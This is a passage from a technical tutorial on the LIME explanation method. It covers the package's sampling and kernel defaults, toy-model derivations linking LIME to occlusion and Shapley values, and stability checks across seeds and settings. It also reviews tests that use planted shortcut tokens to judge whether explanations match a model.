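| Meaning of a zero | the word is missing | the patch shows only its average colour | the column has a different value |
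| How the package draws masks | a random number of words, then a random choice of them | each patch has an even chance of being hidden | each column gets a random value, as common as in the training data |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25, with distances multiplied by 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

For images, Ribeiro and colleagues replace hidden patches with grey in their paper and suggest using Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Two LIME explanations of the same photograph can differ just because one follows the paper and the other follows the software package.

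The package gives each superpixel in an image an even chance of being hidden, so it also hardly ever tries an image close to the original. If a photograph has 50 superpixels, a typical sample has about 25 hidden, and only about three samples in a million have fewer than ten hidden. The kernel gives more weight to the closest samples, but it can't make up for the lack of very close ones. The surrogate is therefore "local" only in a loose sense, because it describes how the classifier behaves on photographs that are about half hidden.

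Tables need an extra step because a column such as age has too many values to treat each as a part. The package divides numerical columns into quartiles, each covering a quarter of the training data, and a one in the mask means that the sample's value falls in the same quartile as the original. Suppose the youngest quartile of an insurer's customers runs up to 35. A driver aged 20 then gets a score for "35 or under", which compares the youngest quartile with everyone else. If the model's price is higher only for drivers under 25, the explanation can't show that, because 20 and 34 count as the same value.

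A random value falls in the original quartile only a quarter of the time, so most sampled rows differ from the original in most columns. The kernel does little to correct this. With the default width, a row in which every column has changed still has a weight of 0.41.

The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes many later versions of LIME that change how it draws samples. ALIME and MeLIME use generative models, US-LIME concentrates on samples near the model's decision boundary, and another approach discards samples that are too unusual. These versions address off-distribution inputs and wasted model runs. *Green LIME* emphasises the waste, since many samples are so far from the original input that their weight is barely above zero. With the package's defaults, about a fifth of the samples for a long text have a weight below 0.1, and the model still has to process them.

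### The toy model again

The three-word model from the occlusion section shows how the regression treats words whose effects depend on each other. Its score is 0.2 + 0.6·(*a* OR *b*) + 0.1·*c*, or the same with AND in place of OR. Three words have only eight masks, so the surrogate can use all of them without sampling. To simplify LIME's kernel, let a mask with *k* words removed have the weight *q*ᵏ, where *q* is between 0 and 1. At *q* = 1 all masks count equally, and a small *q* gives nearly all the weight to masks close to the original. The package's kernel for tables has this form, but its text kernel only resembles it.

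These weights have the same effect as removing each word independently with probability *q*/(1 + *q*). When removals are independent, the coefficient of *a* is the average model score with *a* present minus the average with *a* absent. In the OR model, the OR term always equals 1 when *a* is present. When *a* is absent, it equals 1 only if *b* is present, which has probability 1/(1 + *q*). The difference is *q*/(1 + *q*), so *a* and *b* each have a coefficient of 0.6·*q*/(1 + *q*). In the AND model, the AND term is always 0 when *a* is absent. When *a* is present, it equals 1 only if *b* is also present, so each word has a coefficient of 0.6/(1 + *q*). The word *c* adds 0.1 to the score regardless of which other words are removed, so its coefficient is always 0.1.

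| *q* | *a* and *b* with OR | *a* and *b* with AND | *c* in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 each | 0.30 each | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 each | 0.40 each | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 each | 0.48 each | 0.10 |
| towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 0.60 each | 0.10 |

The last row contains the occlusion scores. As *q* shrinks, only the original input and the three masks with one word removed still affect the fit. A linear surrogate for three words has an intercept and three coefficients, so it can match those four model scores exactly. Each word's coefficient must then equal the drop in the model's score when only that word is removed, which is its occlusion score. The same argument works for any number of parts, so occlusion is LIME with an extremely narrow kernel.

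Han and Srinivas (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, place LIME, occlusion and six other attribution methods in one framework, where all eight approximate the model near one input and differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure error. They also prove that no method can be best for every choice of nearby inputs. In the OR model, *a* and *b* rank above *c* if *q* is greater than 0.2 and below it if *q* is smaller. Both rankings are valid, but the first describes how the model behaves when more of the text is missing, and the second when almost all of it is there. A user who accepts LIME's default kernel width has chosen which of these behaviours to measure, perhaps without realising it.

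The surrogate can fit poorly even when its coefficients look reasonable. At *q* = 1 in the OR model, the surrogate is 0.35 + 0.3·*a* + 0.3·*b* + 0.1·*c*.

| Mask (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Model score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 011 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 110 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 001 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 010 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 000 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The surrogate is off by 0.15 on every mask. For the full text, whose prediction it is supposed to explain, it gives 1.05, which is impossible if the model score is a probability. Its R², the share of the variation in the model score that it accounts for, is about 0.68.

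At *q* = 0.25, the error on the full text falls to 0.024, but the weighted R² also falls, to about 0.40. Close to the original text, removing *a* or *b* alone doesn't change the prediction, so much of the remaining variation comes from removing both, which the surrogate captures badly. R² therefore doesn't indicate how well the surrogate matches the prediction that the user wants to explain.

### What is proved about LIME for text

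In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) studied the package's actual procedure for texts of any length, except for the step that picks *K* parts. They prove that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients approach fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings, so with enough samples two runs should agree.

The theorem is much weaker on how many samples are enough. The number required grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width on Mardaoui and Garreau's scale. At the default of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 10⁶⁹. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the guarantee becomes poor for long texts and narrow kernels. In practice, the coefficients settle with far fewer samples. When they ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, using the default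 5,000 samples, the results matched their predictions closely. The theorem establishes that a stable answer exists, but a user still has to check whether a particular run has reached it.

They also show that explanations are linear in the model. If one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. The two toy models' scores add up to 0.4 + 0.6·*a* + 0.6·*b* + 0.2·*c*, because (*a* OR *b*) + (*a* AND *b*) always equals *a* + *b*. A linear surrogate can reproduce this sum perfectly, so the coefficients from the two models must add up to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 under any weighting, as they do in every row of the table of *q* values.

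A random forest averages many decision trees, so by linearity, LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. This holds only approximately with a finite number of samples, and can fail when LIME keeps only *K* parts, because it may keep different parts for different models.

LIME's most reassuring results come from models so simple that people already know the right explanation. If a model returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. If the model returns 1 only when several words are all present, those words get large coefficients. With a wide kernel, the other words' coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of distinct words in the text.

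Mardaoui and Garreau's main example is a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words clearly higher coefficients than the rest, with "food" highest. Their formulas show why. With a very wide kernel and a long text, each word in a two-word combination gets about 0.5 and each word in a three-word combination about 0.3. The tree can be written as

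food + about·everything − food·about·everything,

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if not. By linearity, "food" gets about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two get about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each.

They also analysed linear models that use TF-IDF, a common way of turning a text into numbers. TF-IDF gives a word a high value if it is frequent in the text but rare in other texts, then scales the values so that their squares add up to 1. The right score for a word is presumably its TF-IDF value times the model's coefficient for it. LIME returns about 1.36 times that product for every word, so the relative sizes of the scores are unchanged. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel, but an experiment with the default width gave a matching result.

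For short texts, the error that shrinks with 1/*d* can be large. With the package's default text settings, *a* and *b* each get about 0.25 in the three-word OR model, and *c* gets about 0.20, twice what it contributes. In the AND model, *a* and *b* each get about 0.35 and *c* gets almost nothing. The package first draws the number of words to remove, so the removals aren't independent, and *c* picks up some of the joint effect of *a* and *b*. This would hardly matter in a review of a hundred words, but it could change the ranking for a prompt divided into three or four passages.

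The proofs that the coefficients converge and that explanations are linear in the model hold for any model with a bounded score, including a neural network. The proofs that LIME finds the right words cover only models simple enough to understand without it, and Mardaoui and Garreau leave more complex models to future work. They also found that changing the kernel width can change a coefficient's sign. The results show that LIME can work on simple models, but give little evidence of how well it works on complex ones.

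### From LIME to Shapley values

The toy model at *q* = 1 gives *a*, *b* and *c* scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which happen to match their Shapley values because no more than two words interact. If three words add 0.6 to the model score only when all are present, equal weights give each word 0.15, while the Shapley value gives each 0.2, which adds up to the full 0.6.

In game theory, the scores from equal weights are called the Banzhaf index, a measure of players' power in a game. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, used certain unequal weights in such a regression and obtained a family of indexes. They interpret the Shapley value as the family's centre of mass. For example, if *r* is the probability of removing each word in the toy model, *a* scores 0.6·*r* in the OR model and 0.6·(1 − *r*) in the AND model.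 Averaged over all values of *r* from 0 to 1, both scores are 0.3, the Shapley value.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, ask which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. They start from three properties they think an attribution should have. *Local accuracy* means that the intercept and the scores add up to the model's score for the input. *Missingness* means that a part absent from the original input gets zero. *Consistency* means that if a part contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other parts are present, its score in the first model is at least as high. They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties.

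LIME's usual settings don't guarantee local accuracy or consistency, and its explanations in the toy example violate both. The surrogate gives 1.05 for a text that the model scores at 0.9, which violates local accuracy. The explanations also violate consistency, because *c* adds exactly 0.1 under every mask in both models, but the package gives it about 0.20 in one and almost nothing in the other.

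Lundberg and Lee's solution, *KernelSHAP*, keeps the linear surrogate and the squared error, drops the complexity penalty and replaces the kernel. For an input with *M* parts, a mask that keeps *s* of them has the weight

π = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*) ],

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of masks that keep *s* parts. When *s* is 0 or *M*, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. This forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on the full input and on the empty one. In practice, the program treats these two matches as fixed conditions and fits the remaining masks.

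In the three-word model, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. The intercept must equal the model's score for the empty text, 0.2, and the three coefficients must add up to 0.7. The best fit for the OR model is 0.2 + 0.3·*a* + 0.3·*b* + 0.1·*c*. It is exact on four masks and off by 0.3 on the other four, whereas the surrogate at *q* = 1 was off by 0.15 on all eight. KernelSHAP therefore matches the model on the empty and full texts but has larger errors on some of the partial texts.

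The two kernels also give very different weights to nearly empty inputs. For an eight-word text, the table shows the combined weight of all masks that remove a given number of words, relative to the combined weight of those that remove one. The LIME column uses the package's defaults and accounts for how often the package draws each kind of mask.

| Words removed | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
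| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | infinite |

KernelSHAP gives texts with a single word left as much weight as texts with a single word missing. The Shapley value requires this because it averages over all orders of adding the words, and each word comes first as often as it comes last. But a one-word review is unlike the text most classifiers were trained on, so KernelSHAP depends more than LIME does on how the model behaves on such unusual inputs.

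Lundberg and Lee try to avoid this problem by defining the value of a set of parts as the model's expected prediction given those parts, rather than its prediction on a damaged input. That expectation is hard to estimate, so they approximate it by assuming that the parts are independent. If they also assume the model is linear, the expectation reduces to the model's prediction with average values filled in for the missing parts, much as LIME does for images. These assumptions fail for most text, where the words around a gap often reveal what is missing.

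Someone who has to divide a prediction completely among the parts of the input needs Shapley values. LIME's kernel makes more sense for someone who mostly cares about inputs similar to the original, though its scores need not add up to any particular total.

### Reasons that a linear surrogate can't express

Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits of their method. The first is that the parts LIME hides may be unable to express what the model relies on. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" relies on the tone of the whole image, which no choice of superpixels can capture. If LIME covers hidden patches with grey, every patch contributes a little sepia, so the explanation spreads the credit across the photograph, whatever it shows. If LIME fills each hidden patch with its average colour, as the package does by default, a fully masked photograph is still sepia. The prediction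 may then hardly change, in which case every coefficient will be close to zero.

A user who suspected that the tone affected the prediction could define a different part, such as "the original colours", and replace it with a black-and-white version. LIME could use this part just as it uses a superpixel, but the user would have to think of it first. The same applies to text when a classifier relies on word order or text length. Occlusion has the same limit, since it also scores only the parts it is given.

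LIME is also limited because a model may not be close to linear even near the input. Suppose a classifier treats two negations as cancelling out. Its score is 1 if a text contains both "never" and "without" or neither of them, and 0 if it contains only one. With equal weights on all masks, the average score is 0.5 whether or not either word is present. LIME therefore gives both words a coefficient of zero, although the prediction depends only on them. On a text that contains both, occlusion gives each word a score of 1, because removing either one lowers the classifier's score from 1 to 0.

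More samples don't solve this, because the error comes from the form of the surrogate, not from chance. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern after comparing LIME with other linear explanations that obey a constraint LIME's explanations violate. On all four datasets, these other explanations had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000, and LIME's error hardly improved as the number of samples grew.

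Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user, and the package returns an R² with every explanation. For the two negations, R² would be zero, a clear sign that the coefficients mean nothing. The fit is less helpful for the sepia photograph. If the prediction stays at "retro" under every mask, a surrogate with a high intercept and no other coefficients predicts every sample almost perfectly, even though it leaves out the colour.

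## Choosing LIME's settings and checking that the explanation is stable

A high R² also doesn't guarantee that LIME would return the same scores a second time. The scores can change when LIME draws different random masks, when the user picks different settings, or when the input changes slightly. Each of these needs its own check, because fixing one problem may not fix the others. For example, repeated runs with 100,000 samples will produce nearly the same scores, but those scores may still depend heavily on the kernel width.

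### What the user has to set

The number of samples is the easiest setting to choose, because the only drawback of extra samples is a longer run time. The package uses 5,000 by default for text and tables. Random error in a coefficient shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The kernel width is harder to choose. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set it and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. The effect of a width also depends on the scale of the distances. For text, the package's default of 25 applies to distances multiplied by 100, so it equals 0.25 on the original scale. Someone who enters 0.25 in the package gets a kernel a hundred times narrower than they intended. In a text with 35 distinct words, a version with one word missing would then have a weight below one ten-millionth, and the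 fit would depend almost entirely on the full text.

For tables, LIME's default kernel width gives substantial weight even to a row in which every column has changed. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that a kernel this wide isn't truly local.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, illustrate the opposite problem with an input of 20 parts, a width of 0.25 and straight-line distance. Each missing part then divides the weight by almost nine million, so a typical random mask, which hides ten parts, has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰. Their conclusion that LIME's defaults can't be expected to yield meaningful explanations is too broad, because the package combines the width of 0.25 with cosine distance for images, which gives a half-hidden image a weight of about 0.5. But the calculation does apply to anyone who takes the distance from the original LIME paper and the width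 from the package.

A kernel that is much too narrow can pull every coefficient towards zero. The ridge regression at the end of LIME adds a fixed penalty for large coefficients, and when the kernel gives the samples tiny weights, this penalty outweighs the weighted errors. At a kernel width of 0.05, LIME's coefficients for a linear text model came out smaller than Mardaoui and Garreau's formula predicted, and they mention the penalty as one possible reason.

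The number of parts shown affects how stable an explanation looks. If LIME shows six words and the sixth and seventh have nearly equal coefficients, the last word on the list can change from run to run even though the coefficients barely change. The user can avoid this by asking for all the coefficients and shortening the list afterwards.

For tables, the user can also turn off the sorting of numbers into quartiles. A coefficient is then the change in the model score per standard deviation of the column, instead of a comparison between one quartile and the rest. The two can differ a lot, so users should state which one they used when they report an explanation.

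### Different random seeds

A *random seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it determines which masks LIME draws. To check that an explanation is stable, one can run LIME several times with different seeds and compare the coefficients. With 50 samples per run, the coefficients for Mardaoui and Garreau's small decision tree varied widely over 100 runs. With 8,000 samples, they were even closer to the predicted values than with the default 5,000.

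Their theorem can't replace this check. At ordinary settings, it guarantees accurate coefficients if the number of samples is at least

2⁹ · 70⁴ · *M*² · *d*⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8*d*/η) / ε²,

where *M* is the largest possible model score, *d* is the number of distinct words, ν is the kernel width, ε is the acceptable error and η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For a review with 35 distinct words, a model score between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula requires about 3 × 10⁹⁶ samples at the default ν of 0.25, mainly because of the factor e¹⁶⁰. A wider kernel doesn't rescue it, since it still requires about 2 × 10³¹ at ν = 1.

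The formula differs so much from the experimental results because it has to hold for every bounded model, including the worst one. Mardaoui and Garreau also suspect that the dependence on text length is much weaker than *d*⁹, because their predictions were just as accurate for a longer review.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this variation for a random forest that uses 12 columns of American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel ran LIME five times on each of 120 people's predictions, with 5,000 samples per run. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means both runs ranked the columns in the same order. The top three columns were usually the same, so changing the seed mostly reordered the less important ones.

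KernelSHAP's rank correlation was 0.997 over three runs, but Patel used 1,500 masks and averaged each over 40 rows of data, which took 60,000 model predictions. LIME had only 5,000, so some of the difference probably comes from the number of predictions.

A single measure of agreement can hide differences between runs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) defines stability as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of explanations from repeated runs. If one run gives three words scores of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10 and another gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, the cosine similarity is 0.997, although the second and third words have swapped ranks. If the second run had instead doubled every score from the first, the similarity would be exactly 1. The range of each word's score across runs is more useful for interpreting an explanation.

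### Different settings

The user can test how much each setting matters by keeping the same masks and changing one setting at a time. Mardaoui and Garreau did this with the word "came" in a Yelp review. Its coefficient was negative at a kernel width of about 10 on the package's scale and positive above 20. A user would therefore conclude that "came" supported the prediction at the default width of 25, but counted against it at a width of 10.

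Both signs can be correct. Suppose a word lowers the model score by 0.1 when another word is present and raises it by 0.3 when that other word is missing. A very narrow kernel gives most of the weight to texts that are almost complete, where the other word is usually present, so the coefficient is about −0.1. If the samples include the other word half the time and all count equally, the coefficient is the average of the two effects, +0.1. More samples would make both numbers more precise but would not bring them closer together.

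Such reversals don't always happen. For the small decision tree, the words were in the same order at widths of 0.05 and 0.35 on the original scale, although the scores varied more between runs at 0.05.

Garreau and von Luxburg showed in 2020 that when LIME explains a linear model on tabular data, its coefficients are proportional to the model's slopes. According to *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026), they also found that some settings reduce an important feature's coefficient to zero.

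Grouping a feature's values into quartiles can by itself make the feature's effect cancel out. Suppose a model's score rises steadily with age, and the average ages in the four quartiles are 28, 40, 47 and 73. For someone in the third quartile, LIME compares an average age of 47 with the average of the other three quartiles, which is also 47, so age gets a coefficient of zero. Turning the quartiles off would fix this, but changing the kernel width wouldn't, because the default distance depends only on which columns have left their original quartile.

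Without quartiles, LIME draws each column's values from a normal distribution, and the spread of that distribution becomes another setting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) tested its effect on artificial data. Three features divided the cases into six groups, and each group had its own linear rule based on other features. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME on one case from each group. By default, the samples spread as widely as the training data, and LIME found the three features that divide the groups but missed the ones that mattered within a group. When they reduced the spread to a tenth, LIME found the three features that mattered within the group.

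The default result is partly right, since a large change in a dividing feature does move a case into another group. But wide sampling can also produce nonzero scores for features that don't affect the prediction near the input. Amoukou and Brunel describe a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. If feature 6 is negative for the case being explained, small changes to features 3 and 4 don't affect the prediction. LIME can still give them nonzero scores, because many of its samples have a positive feature 6.

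### Slightly different inputs

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They proposed ways to measure this, and common explanation methods scored poorly, as Patel recounts. Such measures often divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input. A high ratio means that a small change in the input can greatly change the explanation.

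Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, adapted the idea to business data, where a reported income may be a few per cent off. They add random noise to each number in proportion to its size, compute a new explanation for each noisy copy and average the changes in the scores. They weight each feature's change in proportion to 1 divided by its rank, so a change in the top feature counts most. They then divide the average change by the size of the original explanation, weighted in the same way, and subtract the result from 1 to get an index of stability. Suppose three features have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If noise moves only the top score by 0.1, the index is 0.81. If it moves only the lowest score by 0.1, the index is 0.94.

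A user who applies this check to LIME should use the same seed for the original and the noisy copies. Otherwise the index will also include the random variation between runs. The user should also look at the prediction, because if a small change in income moves an applicant across a threshold in the model, the explanation ought to change.

LIME's quartiles make this check less reliable for tables. The insurer's model from earlier predicts a risk of 0.5 for drivers under 25 or over 75 and 0.1 for everyone else. Suppose that 15% of drivers are under 25, 10% are over 75 and the youngest quartile ends at 35. Drivers aged 24 and 26 get nearly the same LIME score for age, although their risks are 0.5 and 0.1. Drivers aged 34 and 36 both have a risk of 0.1, but the 34-year-old gets a score of about +0.19 and the 36-year-old about −0.13, because they fall in different quartiles. Adding noise to the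 ages would reveal the jump in scores at 35, but not that the scores miss the model's jump in risk at 25.

### What the repairs change

Many versions of LIME try to make it more stable by changing different steps of the procedure. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, changes how samples are drawn. LIME draws masks uniformly and then gives most of them little weight, while one version of GLIME draws masks in proportion to their weight and counts them all equally. Its coefficients approach the same values as LIME's with more samples, but it uses fewer model runs on masks that barely count. This reduces the differences between seeds but doesn't help with choosing the width.

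DLIME removes the randomness by using hierarchical clustering to choose the samples, as Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note in their overview. Repeated runs then give identical results, but so do repeated runs of ordinary LIME with a fixed seed. Identical results therefore don't show that the scores are accurate, and they prevent the user from seeing how much the scores depend on the choice of samples.

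*Which LIME should I trust?* reports that S-LIME instead estimates how many samples it needs for a more stable explanation. This deals directly with random error and is more useful than a fixed default because some models and inputs need more samples than others.

BayLIME replaces the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which can combine the samples with prior beliefs about the coefficients. These priors stay the same between runs, which makes the scores more stable. This stability is weak evidence that the scores are right, because with a strong enough prior they would barely change whatever the model did. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also warn that incorrect priors can bias the result.

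OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances a good fit against stability. Shrestha and colleagues' results for a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, show why a search like this is needed, because no fixed width would have suited both their wine data and their liver-patient data. On the wine data, LIME's typical error rose from 0.009 at a width of 0.1 to 0.652 at the default width. On the liver-patient data, it fell from 0.449 at a width of 0.3 to 0.025 at the default.

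Besides taking computing time, tuning the width for stability and fit changes which inputs the explanation is about. Two customers' explanations might then describe neighbourhoods of very different sizes, and comparing their scores would be misleading. With a very narrow width, the explanation may also fit well only because the model's output hardly changes so close to the input.

### Surrogates that fit better

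Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a piecewise linear surrogate, whose slope can change at certain values. They tested it on five tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier and six kernel widths, and its typical error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of sampling with an ordinary linear surrogate, already had an error 47% lower than LIME's, so much of the improvement seems to come from better sampling.

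The test samples came from the same distribution that HF-LIME and LEMON train on, which gives both an advantage over LIME. But some of LIME's errors are too large to attribute to that alone. For a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width, LIME's typical error was 0.985 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. HF-LIME's was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228, so HF-LIME's more flexible surrogate did not always have the lower error.

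Shrestha and colleagues also call HF-LIME more stable, but they mean that its error varies less from one input to another, not that it returns the same scores with a new seed. The flexible surrogate is also harder to read, because a column may appear in several pieces, which HF-LIME has to combine into one score. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos go further and use a small neural network structured like a decision tree as the surrogate. They report a better fit than LIME's usual surrogates on several tables, but their method takes more computation.

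A lower average error doesn't necessarily make a better explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) compared LIME with linear explanations required to match the model's output exactly at the original input. They trained a neural network on each of 16 tables and explained ten predictions from each, using 5,000 samples and five coefficients per explanation. LIME's surrogate didn't exactly match the model's output in any of the 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 on one table to 0.783 on another. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was more than 1, which is over half the distance between the two classes.

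LIME often had the lower average error on nearby inputs, since it didn't have to match the original output. It did worse on what Koriche and colleagues call *relevance error*, which is how far the model's outputs differ from the original output on nearby inputs that the surrogate scores the same as the original. For example, an explanation might say that a bank approved a loan because of a high income and low debts. If the model rejects 2% of the applicants who share both, the relevance error is 0.02. LIME's relevance error was higher than that of the best alternative explanations on 15 of the 16 tables and the same on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3.

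Koriche and colleagues also varied LIME's settings on four of the tables. As mentioned earlier, the relevance error hardly fell when LIME used more samples. Allowing more coefficients didn't reliably help either. With eight coefficients on the COMPAS data, LIME's error was about four times as high as the alternative's. Concentrating the samples around the input reduced LIME's error on three of the four tables, but it was still higher than the alternative's.

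Relevance error is a limited measure. It mostly tests which five parts a method picks, not how accurate their scores are, because two inputs usually get exactly the same surrogate score only if they agree on every part in the explanation. The alternative explanations are also designed to minimise this error. Still, the results show why agreement between seeds is not enough. With 100,000 samples, LIME's runs should agree very closely, but its choice of parts was no better than with fewer samples.

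### Rounding the data before the prediction

Data pipelines often round or group numbers before a model receives them. Patel also tested how this affects explanations, using the same random forest and the same 120 people. Patel kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. The bands had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel turned off LIME's own grouping into quartiles, which would have grouped even the original ages.

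To judge whether a change in the age score was large, Patel divided it by the typical difference between two runs on unchanged data with different seeds. A ratio below 1 means rounding changed the score less than a new seed typically does.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 |
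| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

For LIME, rounding had a larger effect than changing the seed only when there were three bands. With finer rounding, someone who ran LIME once before and once after could not tell the effect of rounding from chance. Finer rounding still had an effect, which Patel could measure because the runs before and after rounding used the same seed.

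The table doesn't show that LIME is more robust than KernelSHAP. LIME's ratios are low partly because its seed noise is larger. KernelSHAP's scores must also add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in that difference appears in the scores, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. Patel also suggests that LIME's straight line may smooth over the steps that the bands create, but the experiment can't separate these reasons.

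A change in the score isn't necessarily an error either, because the forest's input has changed. With three bands of equal width, the forest receives 29 as the age of everyone under about 41. But the usual checks would not have revealed the change in the score, because the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people and the forest's performance on new data hardly fell. Among people whose predicted class stayed the same, between 45% and 94% had a KernelSHAP age score that changed by more than its seed noise could plausibly explain.

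LIME's R² wasn't informative either. Its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every rounding, and it rose to about 0.62 when Patel turned the quartiles back on. The study covers one column, one table and one model, so its ratios may not hold elsewhere. But comparing every change with the difference between seeds is easy in any study of LIME. Without that comparison, Patel would have counted some random variation as an effect of rounding.

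### A short routine

These checks take little extra work if the user saves the masks and the model scores. The kernel width affects only the weights, so the user can refit the surrogate at another width without rerunning the model.

1. Run LIME with ten different seeds at the default width and keep all the coefficients. If a coefficient varies too much between runs, use four times as many samples to halve the spread.
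2. Fit the surrogates again with half and twice the default width. For a table, also repeat the runs with the quartiles turned off.
3. Make a few small changes to the input that shouldn't matter, keep the seed fixed and compare the changes in the scores with the spread between seeds. Check whether the prediction changed as well.
4. Report the settings and the spread along with each score.

For the film review, a report might list a score of 0.20 for "entertainment" at the default width, with a range of 0.18 to 0.22 over ten seeds and 0.15 to 0.24 across the three widths. If the sign of a word's score changes with the width, as it did for "came", the report should give both signs and the widths at which they occur.

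## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

LIME can give nearly the same explanation in ten runs and be wrong every time. In the earlier example of two negations that cancel out, LIME gives both words a score near zero with any random seed, although the prediction depends only on them. To find such errors, researchers can explain a model whose workings they already know, or they can remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and see how the prediction changes.

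### Models whose reasons are known

Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words per review. Anyone can see which words such a model used by inspecting it. They then asked each explanation method for ten words and measured its *recall*, the share of the words used by the model that the method found. LIME's recall was above 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

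The evidence is strong because the right answer is known, but it is limited in scope. LIME could find all ten words and still rank them in the wrong order, and these models were simple enough to understand without it.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, extended the idea to neural networks by planting a reason for the network to learn. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts and labelled each copy by those tokens alone. They then trained BERT and an LSTM on the original texts plus these copies. Both networks labelled new texts containing the tokens almost perfectly, while networks trained only on the original texts did no better than chance (50%). The networks trained with the copies must therefore have used the planted tokens.

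There were three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another particular token was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two tokens came first. The table shows precision, the share of a method's one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted. The ranges cover short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments. The gradient method scores each token by the size of its gradient.

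| Shortcut | LIME, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient, BERT | Gradient, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Token in context | 0.59–0.88 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Ordered pair | 0.71–0.78 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.51–0.56 |

LIME nearly always found a single token but often missed one of a pair. The gradient method was better than LIME on BERT and mostly much worse on the LSTM, so a good result on one network doesn't carry over to another. LIME's settings also mattered. For these results, LIME used 3,000 samples and replaced missing words with an "unknown" token. With 100 samples, precision for ordered pairs in long reviews fell from 0.71 to 0.44 on BERT. Deleting the words instead, as the lime package does by default, gave lower precision on average.

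Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ran a similar test that included occlusion. They gave film reviews random labels and added a clue to each review that indicated its label. When the clue was one inserted word, such as "terrible" or "excellent", LIME and occlusion both found it every time. When it was an inserted sentence, both had a precision of 0.72. The hardest clue consisted of small changes throughout the review, such as "a" in place of "the" for one label and the reverse for the other. LIME's precision was then 0.63 and occlusion's 0.40, compared with 0.27 for a random ranking. Occlusion probably did badly because many words pointed to the same label, so removing one of them barely changed the prediction.

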